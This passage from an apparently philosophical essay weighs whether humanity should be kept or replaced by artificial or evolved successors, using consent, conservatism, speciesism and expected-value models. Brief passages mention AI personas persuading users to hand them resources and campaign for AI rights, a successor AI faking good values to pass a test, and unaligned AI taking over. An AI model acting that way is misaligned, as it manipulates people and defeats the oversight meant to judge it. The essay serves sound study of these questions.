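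One objection is that claims sometimes give way when enough is at stake. A government may quarantine travellers during an epidemic, and the successors might outnumber humans by trillions. But a quarantine protects people who would otherwise fall ill, whereas nobody suffers if the successors are never built. A commenter makes this point under *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), a post by the AI researcher Nina Panickssery, and another replies that he is very glad to exist and that new beings would be glad too. Their gladness may be a reason to create them, but it is a much weaker reason to kill or sterilise existing people, unless total happiness is all that matters. Once successors exist, they too have claims, and neither side may exterminate the other.

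A sufficiently powerful AI might kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Torres notes that followers of Epicurus, who held that death cannot harm the person who dies, might not consider this bad. They could still object that nobody had agreed to it.

If everyone agreed, the argument from claims would not apply. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches the same conclusion from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if extinction placed no burden on any living person against their will. David Benatar, who thinks human extinction would be good, likewise accepts only a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, and rejects a "killing-extinction".

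Genuine consent would be hard to get, though. The last generations would grow old in emptying towns because of choices their predecessors made. Torres points out that people in trouble could no longer comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. Benatar thinks the final generation might be so miserable that having a few more children to soften the decline would be justified. Robot nurses could do the practical work but might not relieve the grief. Dissenters are also a problem, as they were for Shiller's plan, because a small group could be enough to keep humanity going. Estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000.

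People would also need to decide without being manipulated, and the AI advising them might be the one that stood to inherit. Kulveit says that some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If an old man took advice from a charming new lodger and changed his will to leave him the house, most people would distrust the will. Even if the lodger's arguments were good, the old man's agreement would be poor evidence that they were.

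Kulveit adds that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled and sacrificed to get humanity this far. This is a weaker argument, because those ancestors also wanted their descendants to keep their religions and monarchies, and few people now feel bound by those wishes.

### Projects that need a human future

Samuel Scheffler's story about a catastrophe thirty days after one's own death suggests that people's projects depend on others living later. His explanation, in a passage that Torres quotes, is that valuing something is closely connected with wanting it to last. Singing, friendship and family celebrations consist of human activity and would end with humanity, so people who value them have a reason to want humanity to continue, apart from any benefit to future people. *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (University of Oxford, 2015), a summary of one of his lectures,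 calls this wish for valued things to last conservative and traces concern for future generations to attachments people already have.

Successors could sing and make friends too. How far this answers Scheffler depends on what people value. Someone who loves music might be content for robots to play it for each other, but someone who loves how grandparents teach children the songs of their village would lose almost all of what they love. Most people care about both, so a good successor would save only some of what they value.

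The argument also weakens if the end comes slowly. If births fell over five centuries, each generation could adjust its plans. Fewer people would plant oak woods or found universities, and the last humans might choose projects they could finish themselves. People alive today would still have their reason to object, but their descendants might not share it. A critic can therefore accuse Scheffler of favouring the attachments of whoever is alive now. His lecture discusses the worry that this is an irrational bias. A defender can answer that everyone has to act on the concerns they have, and that the successors would too.

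In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to such value is to sustain it. On this view, people should keep humanity going for roughly the reason they should save a species of whale, and not in order to produce as many happy lives as possible. This reason doesn't depend on anybody's plans, so it would count against even a painless extinction that everyone agreed to. But the argument needs an account of what is valuable about humanity, and if the answer is reason and culture, a successor might have both.

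### The value of what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. He described two ways of caring about a thing for more than the amount of value it has. A person can value it as the particular thing it is, as a villager may love one old oak and not merely the shade it gives. Or she can value it because of its relation to her, as a widow values her husband's scratched watch. If humanity deserves either attitude, people have a reason to keep it even if a successor would be better.

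Humans already replace one another as people die and others are born. Someone who wants to conserve humanity can't object to that, so what they want to preserve must be something that continues through these changes, such as the human family line or way of life. Similarly, a choir founded in 1400 is still the same choir, though none of its first singers remain. But it would end if the cathedral dismissed all the singers and used a recording instead, even if the recording sounded better.

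Some of Cohen's opponents think they can explain his cases without his principle. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who judges acts by their results can count historical significance as valuable for its own sake. The old oak then has more value than a finer young one, and we can explain why it should be kept without a bias against replacement. On this view, humanity's few hundred thousand years of history would add to its value, but a good enough successor could still outweigh it.

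Philosophers also disagree about why existing things should come first. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three versions of the view, finds problems in two, and prefers one he calls "object-affecting". The name echoes the idea, from arguments about future people, that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone. By similar reasoning, something that exists is lost if humanity ends, whereas a successor that is never built loses nothing.

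The main weakness is that Cohen didn't say how strong the bias should be. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes his warning that readers should not expect him to weigh this truth against conflicting ones. A bias of unknown size is a good reason to refuse a slightly better successor. It doesn't settle whether to refuse one a thousand times better, although it does favour any arrangement in which humanity stays and the successor lives elsewhere.

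Cohen's argument applies to a gentle, voluntary ending as well as to a massacre, because something valuable would be lost either way. But it doesn't count against an evolved successor, which would arrive after humans had gone. If crows had built a civilisation by then, the same bias towards keeping existing things of value would favour keeping theirs over replacing it with revived humans.

### Preferring one's own kind

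Panickssery opposes replacing humanity because she is loyal to it. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about her species. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required human biology, but says that she prefers her own kind, that this preference is part of her biology, and that most people share it.

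Her example involves more than partiality, because killing or sterilising even a stranger to make room for someone happier would be monstrous. A better test is a family whose members all freely decide not to have children and to leave the house to a deserving stranger. Partiality explains why an aunt might be sad that the family was ending. It gives her a reason to hope they change their minds, but hardly a right to stop them.

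The appeal to biology needs more support too. In reply to Panickssery, one commenter said he has an inborn wish to hurt people who oppose him and works hard to suppress it. Another answered that the two cases differ because a preference for humans doesn't sabotage a person's other goals. But it can if one of those goals is the happiness of every conscious being. The argument should rest on whether people still endorse the preference after thinking about it, and many do.

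The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality more carefully in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argued that the universe has no point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it. He also argued that people value things as the creatures they are, and that being human plays a large part in their moral thinking. Rescuers who hear that there are people in a burning building don't ask how intelligent or self-aware those people are before going in. Favouring humans therefore means only that they matter more "to us", and Williams saw no higher authority that could overrule this. His argument directly challenges Sutton, who welcomes succession from what he calls the point of view of the universe.

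Critics reply that their view doesn't depend on what matters to the universe. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) examines at length the objections of Savulescu, who says that suffering is bad, that rationality matters, and that people have reason to care about both. Williams had asked why those properties should count when being human does not. If they count because people care about them, then humanity counts too, because people also care about it. Grau adds that even if some reasons are independent of what anyone cares about, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humans, just as parents may have reason to care about their own child. These arguments suggest that partiality toward humans is as well grounded as rival views, but they don't show that it outweighs a great deal of happiness elsewhere.

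Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes in all the world's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who felt all of it would want to destroy the planet. Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for opposing speciesism, and Savulescu object that the observer would feel the world's happiness as well. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. But impartiality doesn't require feeling everything, since a judge can weigh the interests of two families fairly without suffering as they do.

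At the end of his essay, Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and very experienced at running peaceful societies. They offer to rid humans, painlessly, of their prejudices and some of their culture. In a further version, they conclude that this part of the universe will not improve until humans are gone. Someone committed to wholly impartial principles might have to agree, and Williams asks such a person, "Which side are you on?"

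The question shows that people have a use for loyalty to their species, but the aliens could ask it of each other. If humans may favour their own kind, so may a successor. Partiality can therefore explain why humans should resist replacement, but it gives the successor no reason to stop. Williams did suggest one peaceful outcome, in which two species that share moral principles but cannot live together agree to leave each other alone and live apart.

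### Family love or racial prejudice

Singer, quoted in Cushing's *Against “Humanism”*, defines speciesism as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He thinks speciesism is wrong for the same reason that racism and sexism are, because each treats people or animals differently based on a characteristic that doesn't matter morally. If two beings suffer equally, it is hard to see why the species of one should make its pain count for less.

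Williams thought that people defend the human prejudice, if it is one, differently from racism. Racists who had to defend themselves usually made false claims about intelligence or character, while people who say "it's a human being" rarely give a further reason because they think this one is enough. He admitted that the difference doesn't prove their attitude innocent. Savulescu replies that the difference is also accidental, since people could defend the human prejudice with bad arguments, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that a fact about how people think can be deep even if it might have been otherwise.

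Williams's other contrast is less useful for arguing against artificial successors. He argued that the only question about animals is how humans should treat them, because animals can't argue back, whereas a man who thought of women or other races that way would already be prejudiced. AI systems can argue back, and Williams said that anyone who thought the same way about intelligent aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem.

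Savulescu also asks what people would do if half the population turned out to be made of silicon. They would probably carry on as before, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks it shows only that the ordinary idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. People would go on treating their silicon neighbours as human because they had grown up and grown old with them. This is a good reply, but it weakens partiality as an argument against artificial successors. If a silicon neighbour can be "one of us", perhaps a machine that a family has raised and loved for twenty years can be too.

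Whether attachment to humanity is more like family love or racial prejudice depends on what people use it to justify. A mother who spends her savings on her son's schooling doesn't think other children's pain matters less, and she expects other mothers to do the same for theirs. Poisoning his rivals before an exam would be quite different. Wanting humanity to continue, and declining to build a replacement, is like paying for the schooling. Torturing a conscious AI because it isn't human would be closer to the poisoning. The comparison with family is imperfect, because nobody shares a life with eight billion people. Loyalty to the species is more like patriotism, which can be decent or vicious.

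### How much partiality

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) tries to measure the strength of such ties. It treats a person's or community's identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that others can carry to different degrees. To judge an outcome, a community multiplies each being's well-being, *w*, by that being's connectedness to the community's pattern, *c*, and adds up the results. If *c* were the same for everyone, this would be utilitarianism, and if it were zero for everyone but oneself, it would be egoism. Hendrycks wants something in between. He thinks the mayor of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to power a computer that feels bliss far beyond any human's, because the mayor holds office on behalf of a particular community.

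To avoid double counting, the sum divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among the beings that carry it. A hundred trillion barely happy AIs that have only general knowledge in common with humanity therefore can't outweigh it by numbers alone, and Hendrycks shows that adding them would lower the total.

However, his proof assumes that the newcomers are worse off than the humans. If they are better off, adding them raises the total instead. The formula can also favour full replacement. Suppose the successors together carry a share *g* of humanity's pattern, while the humans carry all of it. Replacement then gives a higher total when the successors' average well-being is more than 1/*g* times that of the humans. If *g* is a tenth, the successors must be more than ten times as well off, however many there are.

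Nobody knows how to measure *g*. Hendrycks expects unfamiliar AIs to share almost none of humanity's history, but models trained on human writing might carry a large part of the pattern. At *g* = 0.8, a successor would only have to be 25 per cent better off than humanity to be preferred. The rule on shared credit also gives an ordinary person whose memories and habits resemble their neighbours' less weight than an eccentric, although most people would say that both have the same claim to live.

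### Whether gradual change is acceptable too

Few opponents of replacement want humans to stay exactly as they are. Panickssery accepts very gradual improvement if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it, and nobody is replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to humanity's evolution from apes, and contrasts it with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

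She might also accept a much faster version in which her family became uploads and evolved inside a computer, provided that the copies were faithful and every generation lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, not as a way of getting grandchildren. She is less sure about editing her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own distant descendant, but thinks she might agree if she could reflect on each step.

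Cohen's principle seems less favourable to enhancement, since enhancement replaces existing human traits with better ones. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) developed his remarks into an argument against enhancement, but concluded that it doesn't support a sweeping objection and may even favour enhancements that preserve what is valuable in people. A drug that kept an old violinist's hands steady would be an example.

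Endorsing every step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because each generation judges the next by values that have already shifted a little. A thousand small changes, each welcome at the time, could produce people who would have horrified the first generation. Values have changed this way through much of history. Medieval peasants might be appalled by their descendants' lack of religion, though the descendants don't mind it. If approval at every step is enough, it also permits Shiller's gradual replacement, in which willing parents raise artificial children. Those children would come from humans through upbringing instead of birth, and it is hard to say why only birth should count.

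Partiality toward humanity may be only a weak reason to preserve it over very long periods. Hendrycks holds that connectedness fades as memories and customs change, and he expects beings a million years from now to be strangers to us in every way relevant to connectedness. Someone who accepts this has little reason, on grounds of loyalty, to prefer remote human descendants to an artificial successor that recently absorbed human culture.

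Living people still have claims when change is gradual, including those who don't want to take part. According to a commenter, one of Panickssery's worries is a future in which most people consider having an ordinary, unenhanced child a form of abuse and forbid it. No one would die, and nearly everyone might approve, but parents who wanted such a child would have as much right to object as people sterilised by a machine.

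## The prudential case: chances of success and choices that cannot be undone

Someone who feels no loyalty to humanity, and cares only about how the far future turns out, may still have good reasons to preserve humanity. Humans already exist, whereas a successor species might never evolve and a successor AI might turn out badly. Human extinction is also permanent, so nobody could undo it if it proved to be a mistake. These reasons depend on how likely each future is and how good it would be, so different estimates can reverse the conclusion.

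### Tonn's comparison

Bruce Tonn's *Futures sustainability* (2007) starts from the fact that the Sun will one day destroy the Earth. Life will end with the planet unless some of it has moved elsewhere, which he thinks only intelligent beings could arrange. Animals could not foresee or plan for past mass extinctions, and life survived them by luck. Finding and settling a planet around another star might take tens or hundreds of thousands of years, so Tonn asks whether humans are more likely to manage it than some species that evolved after them.

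Let *p* be the probability that humans survive and carry life beyond the Earth's end. Let *r* be the probability that intelligent life would evolve again in time if humans went extinct, and *s* the probability that the new species would then succeed. If humans go extinct, life outlasts the Earth with probability *r* × *s*, so human extinction is better for life only if *r* × *s* is greater than *p*.

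If *r* is smaller than *p*, extinction cannot be better, because *s* is at most 1. If *r* is larger, the answer depends on *s*. Tonn argues that *s* is unlikely to differ much from *p*, since a new species is as likely to be worse than humans as better. If *s* equals *p*, then *r* × *s* is smaller than *p* whenever re-evolution is less than certain, so human survival is better. With *p* and *s* both at 0.2 and *r* as high as 0.9, for example, life has an 18 per cent chance without humans and a 20 per cent chance with them. Tonn thinks *r* is low, as he had already argued in *Distant futures and the environment* (2002).

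He concedes that if humans cannot learn to change their behaviour, it would be better for life on Earth if they died out soon, because that would leave more time for a more capable species to evolve. In his terms, *p* would then be close to zero, and even a small chance of a successful successor would be better than none.

But there would be little reason to hurry. If the Earth stays habitable for another 500 million years, waiting 10,000 years to find out whether humans can change would take 0.002 per cent of that time. The harm humans did to other species during the wait would matter more, since a planet with fewer animal species might be less likely to produce another intelligent one.

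Tonn also uses "H. sapiens" broadly, to mean present-day humans and any species that comes from them by evolution or engineering. He does this because he cares more about intelligent life surviving than about the form it takes. Remote descendants who were genetically engineered and lived around another star would therefore count as a human success. His comparison supports humanity only against a successor that would have to start again from other animals.

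### Adding value and motivation

The comparison measures only whether life escapes. A civilisation that spread slavery across the galaxy would count as much as one that spread happiness. To fix this, let *H* be the value of the future that humans would create if they succeeded, and *S* the value of the successor's. Extinction then leads to a better expected outcome only if

*r* × *s* × *S* > *p* × *H*

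which means that *S*/*H* must be greater than *p*/(*r* × *s*).

It also helps to split *s* into three parts: the probabilities that the new species develops the ability to build large technology, is motivated to use that ability, and survives long enough to finish. Humans have already partly demonstrated the ability and the motivation. They have walked on the Moon, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. An intelligent species of crow might never learn to smelt metal, or might learn to but take no interest in other planets.

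Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3. Suppose also that the new species has a 50 per cent chance of developing the ability, a 50 per cent chance of being motivated if it does, and then the same 20 per cent chance of surviving as humans have. Then *s* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05, and *r* × *s* is 0.015. The successor's future would have to be worth more than 13 times as much as the human one for extinction to have the higher expected value.

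All of these numbers are guesses, and the example is generous to humans in one way, because nobody has yet settled another planet or kept any project going for 10,000 years. If humans have only an 80 per cent chance of having enough ability and the same chance of having enough motivation, *p* falls to 0.128. The successor's future would still have to be worth 8.5 times as much as humanity's.

In another way the example is unfair to humans, because it assumes that no successor could evolve if they fail. If a pandemic killed everyone 2,000 years from now, another species could still evolve afterwards. Keeping humanity would then be worth *p* × *H* plus (1 − *p*) × *r* × *s* × *S*. Extinction now is better only if *r* × *s* × *S* is greater than *H*, whatever the value of *p*, because choosing extinction now changes the result only in cases where humans would have succeeded. With the numbers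 above, the successor's future would have to be worth about 67 times as much as ours.

The right figure for these numbers is somewhere between 13 and 67, depending on how humans would fail. A pandemic might leave other animals unharmed. A civilisation that ruined most ecosystems first, or built an AI that took over the planet, would probably leave no room for a successor to evolve.

Tonn's assumption that *s* is close to *p* rests on ignorance about the new species, but people do know something about the conditions it would face. Tonn warns that humans may use up the concentrated fuels that a later civilisation would need. The species would also have less time left before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. And if humans had died because of their own technology, that would be some evidence that technological species tend to die that way.

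However, a new species might have some advantages over humanity. Many of the worst dangers to humans, such as nuclear war, come from conflict, and a more peaceful species might avoid them. The new species might also learn from the ruins of human cities. But if both futures would be equally valuable, *p* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3, it would need a 67 per cent chance of success, more than three times humanity's. Someone who thinks humans are doomed can accept a much lower figure, but only if they think humans are unusually likely to fail. If intelligent species in general are likely to fail, *s* is low too.

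### When the successor is artificial

An AI that took humanity's place would not have to evolve, so *r* is 1. It might also be much harder to destroy than a biological species. Machines don't need air or crops, they could switch themselves off during a voyage of 50,000 years, and they could store copies of themselves in many places. If such an AI had a 0.9 chance of outlasting the Earth, and *p* were still 0.2, its future would need to be worth only 22 per cent as much as a human one for replacement to break even.

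That is a large change from 13 times, but it comes from comparing AI with humans who don't have AI. If people can build machines that can settle the galaxy, they could use those machines to look for asteroids, develop vaccines and pilot ships full of humans. If this help raised *p* to 0.6, the AI's future would have to be worth at least 67 per cent as much as ours. If it raised *p* to 0.9, the AI would be no more likely to succeed than we would, and only a better future could justify replacement.

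Humans with AI might still be less secure than AI alone, because they could lose control of it or use it to fight wars. But losing control could lead to an artificial successor whose values nobody had chosen.

A high chance of survival also doesn't indicate a good future. A paperclip maximiser might be more likely than a kind AI to outlast the Earth, since it would use no resources on art or on the comfort of its robots. Much of the doubt about an evolved successor is whether it would ever exist or build anything, while the main doubt about an artificial one is whether what it built would be worth having. People may be able to learn more about the value of what an artificial successor would build before they decide.

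### Waiting for better information

Suppose a human future is worth 1. A proposed artificial successor has a 40 per cent chance of creating a future worth 3, perhaps because its members would be conscious and very happy, and a 60 per cent chance of creating one worth nothing. The expected value of replacing humanity today is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. Someone who had to choose now and cared only about expected value would replace humanity.

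But suppose that by waiting they could get a perfect test of whether the successor would be good. In the 40 per cent of cases where it would be, they would go ahead and get 3. In the other 60 per cent, they would keep humanity and get 1. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 + 0.6, or 1.8. The extra 0.6 is the option value, and it comes entirely from the cases in which the test stops them from replacing humanity with a bad successor.

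No real test would be perfect. Suppose it is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the successor is good or bad. The successor then has a 32 per cent chance of being good and passing, which adds 0.96, and a 12 per cent chance of being worthless and passing, which adds nothing. In the remaining 56 per cent of cases it fails and humanity continues, which adds 0.56. The total is 1.52. In general, a test with accuracy *a* gives 0.4 + 1.4*a*, so waiting is better than replacing humanity now if the test is right more than about 57 per cent of the time.

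Waiting is also risky, because a war or an engineered disease might destroy everything of value before the results came in. With a perfect test, waiting is better unless the chance of such a loss is above 33 per cent, since 1.8 × 0.67 is about 1.2. With the 80 per cent test, the limit is 21 per cent.

These limits are far higher than any risk of extinction people should accept. *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives acceptable risks from three obligations, one of which is to keep options open for later generations. All of these risks are at or below 10^−20, or one in a hundred billion billion. This standard can't help anyone choose between waiting and replacement, because neither comes close to meeting it. The 33 per cent figure is only the point at which waiting becomes the worse gamble, and people who wait would still have good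 reason to reduce the danger.

Waiting wins in the model mainly because it is the only reversible choice. If people keep humanity, they can still create a successor later. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* similarly argues that as long as humans stay in control, they can always build AIs with the preferences they want. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has taken seriously the idea that some unaligned AIs might be good successors. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he still concludes that an aligned AI would be preferable. An aligned AI could help its makers study the question for a few centuries, whereas an unaligned one might already have settled it.

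The weakest part of the model is the test, since consciousness is hard to detect in a machine and a clever AI could fake good values. A test that such an AI could always pass would be useless. Waiting also helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. If the test were no better than a coin toss after a thousand years of neglect, following it would be worth only 1.1, which is less than replacing humanity at the start.

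The model also assumes that a passed test is enough to justify replacement, but living people would still have claims against being killed or sterilised. Those claims make the case for waiting stronger than it is on the numbers alone.

### The cost of delay

A long wait seems to waste a great many possible lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the loss from the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10^13 stars, and Bostrom uses an estimate that advanced technology could draw on each one to power 10^42 computing operations a second. If running a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support about 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay therefore loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Even if everyone had to be biological, the loss would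 be more than ten trillion possible lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total welfare should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, although this sounds like an argument for getting to the stars as fast as possible, with whatever kind of mind can leave first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of what is possible, whereas a catastrophe could lose all of it. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, waiting 1,000 years for a better test of a successor does no more harm than adding one ten-thousandth of a percentage point of risk. The wait would hardly change the 1.8 in the example above.

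The delay matters more for an evolved successor. If another intelligent species took 100 million years to appear, the wait could be as bad as a ten-percentage-point increase in existential risk. This is another reason to keep humanity, though a weaker one than the doubt about whether the species would appear at all.

Bostrom thinks, however, that people who care mainly about those alive today should care about speed as well as safety. On their view, he says, possible people who never exist lose nothing, but existing people may die of old age before the benefits of new technology arrive.

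He develops the point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people alive now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If nothing else changed, people would then live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it at once, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

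The 97 per cent figure is the point at which average life expectancy would be the same either way. Many people would reject a gamble that had only a slightly better average and a 96 per cent chance of killing their children. The figure also depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

It is also usually possible to delay superintelligence without giving it up. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay in most cases is a few years or less. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting gains little. In many cases, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*,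 reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even if Bostrom is right, he has not given a reason to replace humanity. In his surgery comparison, replacement corresponds to the patient's death. A superb successor would not make up for that loss, because his model counts only the years that existing people live. Someone who wants AI quickly so that their parents won't die should be especially unwilling to accept an AI that replaces their parents.

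Bostrom's survey of earlier work describes a rule from a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the risks of waiting against the risk of launching. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk of some other disaster. A similar rule works for choosing a successor. If the test is 80 per cent accurate and there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing everything, people should keep waiting as long as research improves the accuracy by more than about half a percentage point a year.

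Whoever makes the decision may not follow such a rule, though. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher one. An ageing billionaire who hopes that AI will cure him loses far more from a 30-year delay than his grandchildren do. The people with the most power to end the delay may therefore have the strongest reasons to end it early.

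### If humans lock in bad values

Waiting keeps the choice open only if people later choose well, and they might not. A dictator with an army of AI systems could make his own values permanent, or voters could decide that no artificial mind will ever have rights, however much it suffers.

The simplest version of this worry is that humans would refuse to create a successor even after it had passed a perfect test. If the chance that they would act on a favourable result is *h*, waiting is worth 1 + 0.8*h*. That is better than replacing humanity now if *h* is greater than 25 per cent, so waiting can be the better choice even if humans would probably refuse.

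Lock-in could also make the human future worthless, which counts the same in the calculation as losing everything, so the limit is again 33 per cent. If the locked-in future would be worse than nothing, the limit is lower. It falls to about 21 per cent for a future of widespread torture with a value of −1. Whether the real risk is that high is a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks it is has a serious argument against waiting.

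According to the option value argument, humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether it ought to continue. The strongest doubts about this argument come from people who worry about vast future suffering. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that in the worst futures, nobody would have both the power and the will to shut society down, because a society able to reflect calmly on that choice would probably not have become a dystopia.

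In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up values for settling space. They are unsure both which moral view they would hold after long reflection and who will control the future.

| Moral view after reflection | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness | −100 | −10 |
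| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. If good rulers would stay on Earth after learning that settling space was wrong, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. But the −100 doesn't change, because indifferent rulers wouldn't use the option. In another model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put this kind of option value at only 0.07.

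The option may also expire. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post quotes, points out that once people have settled distant stars, they may be too far apart to agree on anything. A commenter adds that even thoughtful humans might choose terrible things, such as harsh punishment for outsiders, and says he trusts himself with an open choice much more than he trusts humanity with one.

These objections show that keeping humans alive is not enough to make the future good, but they are much weaker as objections to delaying replacement. Anyone who replaces humanity today also hands the future to rulers whose values are uncertain, before finding out whether those rulers are indifferent. If they are, the −100 is just as bad when machines cause it. And replacement could be the most complete form of lock-in, since no humans would be left to object.

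Forethought's essay on handing decisions to reflective AIs offers a better reply. It argues that human values will change greatly over long periods whatever people do, so refusing to hand over control cannot preserve today's values. That is probably true over a million years. But it shows only that the future is uncertain whether or not people hand over control, and if they keep control, they can still change their minds.

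### The expected value of preventing extinction

The examples so far assume that a human future would be worth something. If it would be bad on the whole, preventing extinction could do harm even if no successor would replace humanity. The Sentience Institute points out that prioritizing extinction prevention depends on human expansion into space having a highly positive expected value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz find no clear answer in today's world. In their rough model, humans spread to other planets and take animals with them. When they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, the total was positive, because happy humans counted for most of it. Weighting by the square root of that number made insects and other small animals count for much more, and the total became negative. Changing a few other uncertain assumptions could also reverse the result.

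They put more trust in an argument about what future people will want. Those people might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or care about things that seem neutral to us, but they are very unlikely to want exactly what we would think bad. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would not specifically aim to prevent happy lives. Good futures would therefore contain much that someone deliberately made good, while few bad futures would contain much that someone deliberately made bad.

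The weakness of this argument is that indifference can cause enormous harm. Few people want chickens to suffer, but farms keep billions of them in miserable conditions because that makes meat cheap. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that such side effects could outweigh the intended good, particularly if future beings used conscious digital minds as tools. They still judge the expected value to be positive on most welfare-based moral views, except those on which suffering matters much more than happiness.

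They also consider what would happen if humans disappeared and another civilisation settled space. Suppose a human future would contain 3 units of good and 1 of bad, for a net value of 2, and that without humans there is a 30 per cent chance of another civilisation half as large, with half the ratio of good to bad. That civilisation would produce 1.2 units of good and 0.8 of bad, for a net value of 0.4. Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12, so preventing human extinction is worth 1.88 rather than 2.

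A pessimist might expect a human future to contain 1 unit of good and 3 of bad, for a net value of −2. On the same assumptions, the other civilisation would produce about 0.29 units of good and 1.71 of bad, so a 30 per cent chance of it is worth about −0.43. Preventing extinction replaces that chance with the human future, and is therefore worth about −1.57 rather than −2. The possibility of a worse successor changes the pessimist's estimate more than the optimist's, so someone who finds the two views equally likely should become more favourable to human survival.

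This depends on the successor being worse by our standards. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect it to be, because our values probably depend partly on human culture and brain structure. They report that several early readers disagreed, thinking that their own values, after enough reflection, would not depend on anything specifically human. By those readers' standards, an evolved successor might do as well as humans, and the adjustment could be much smaller or even go the other way.

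Work to prevent extinction can also prevent smaller disasters that would damage the long-term future. A vaccine programme meant to prevent extinction would also help to stop a plague that killed a billion people. The survivors of such a plague might rebuild with crueller values or rush to develop dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that preventing such disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. They expect a smaller added benefit from work on unaligned AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to leave a damaged civilisation.

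### If other civilisations would use the space

If humans never leave the Earth, someone else may settle the stars they would have reached. Bostrom notes in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else would get there first. *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives a best guess that 84 per cent of humanity's share would go to others if humans never used it, and a more cautious estimate of 64 per cent.

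Both figures depend on how people should make decisions, which is disputed. In a large enough universe, exact copies of people on Earth may live on distant planets and make the same choices. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their own choices cause, while under evidential decision theory they should also consider what those choices reveal about their copies' choices.

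If people ignore the copies, the possibilities that matter most are those in which humanity is alone, because its descendants could then use the most space. No other civilisation would be there to take that space, so the hypothesis is mostly false. If people include the copies, possibilities with more civilisations get more weight, because they contain more copies. The estimates of 64 and 84 per cent apply only in that case, so someone who doubts that distant copies should affect decisions on Earth can largely set those estimates aside.

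Even if the 84 per cent figure is right, the importance of human survival depends on what other civilisations would do with the space. Extinction would lose 16 per cent of the value of the human future if they used the space as well as humans would, 58 per cent if they used it half as well, and all of it if they produced nothing of value. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, which introduces the same series, considers the extreme case in which others would take all of the space, leaving only the question of whether having human ancestors makes a civilisation any better.

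The estimates leave out the possibility that an evolved successor could claim some of the space itself, since the Earth may stay habitable for another one to two billion years. But stars burn their fuel even when nobody is using it, so whoever arrived later would find less, which partly offsets this omission.

The hypothesis has very different implications for an artificial successor. If a pandemic killed everyone, other civilisations could still settle most of the space that humans had left empty. An unaligned AI that killed everyone and then spread at close to the speed of light would take that space. If it filled the space with paperclips, the loss would include everything that other civilisations might have done there.

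## The evolutionary record: whether another technological species would arise

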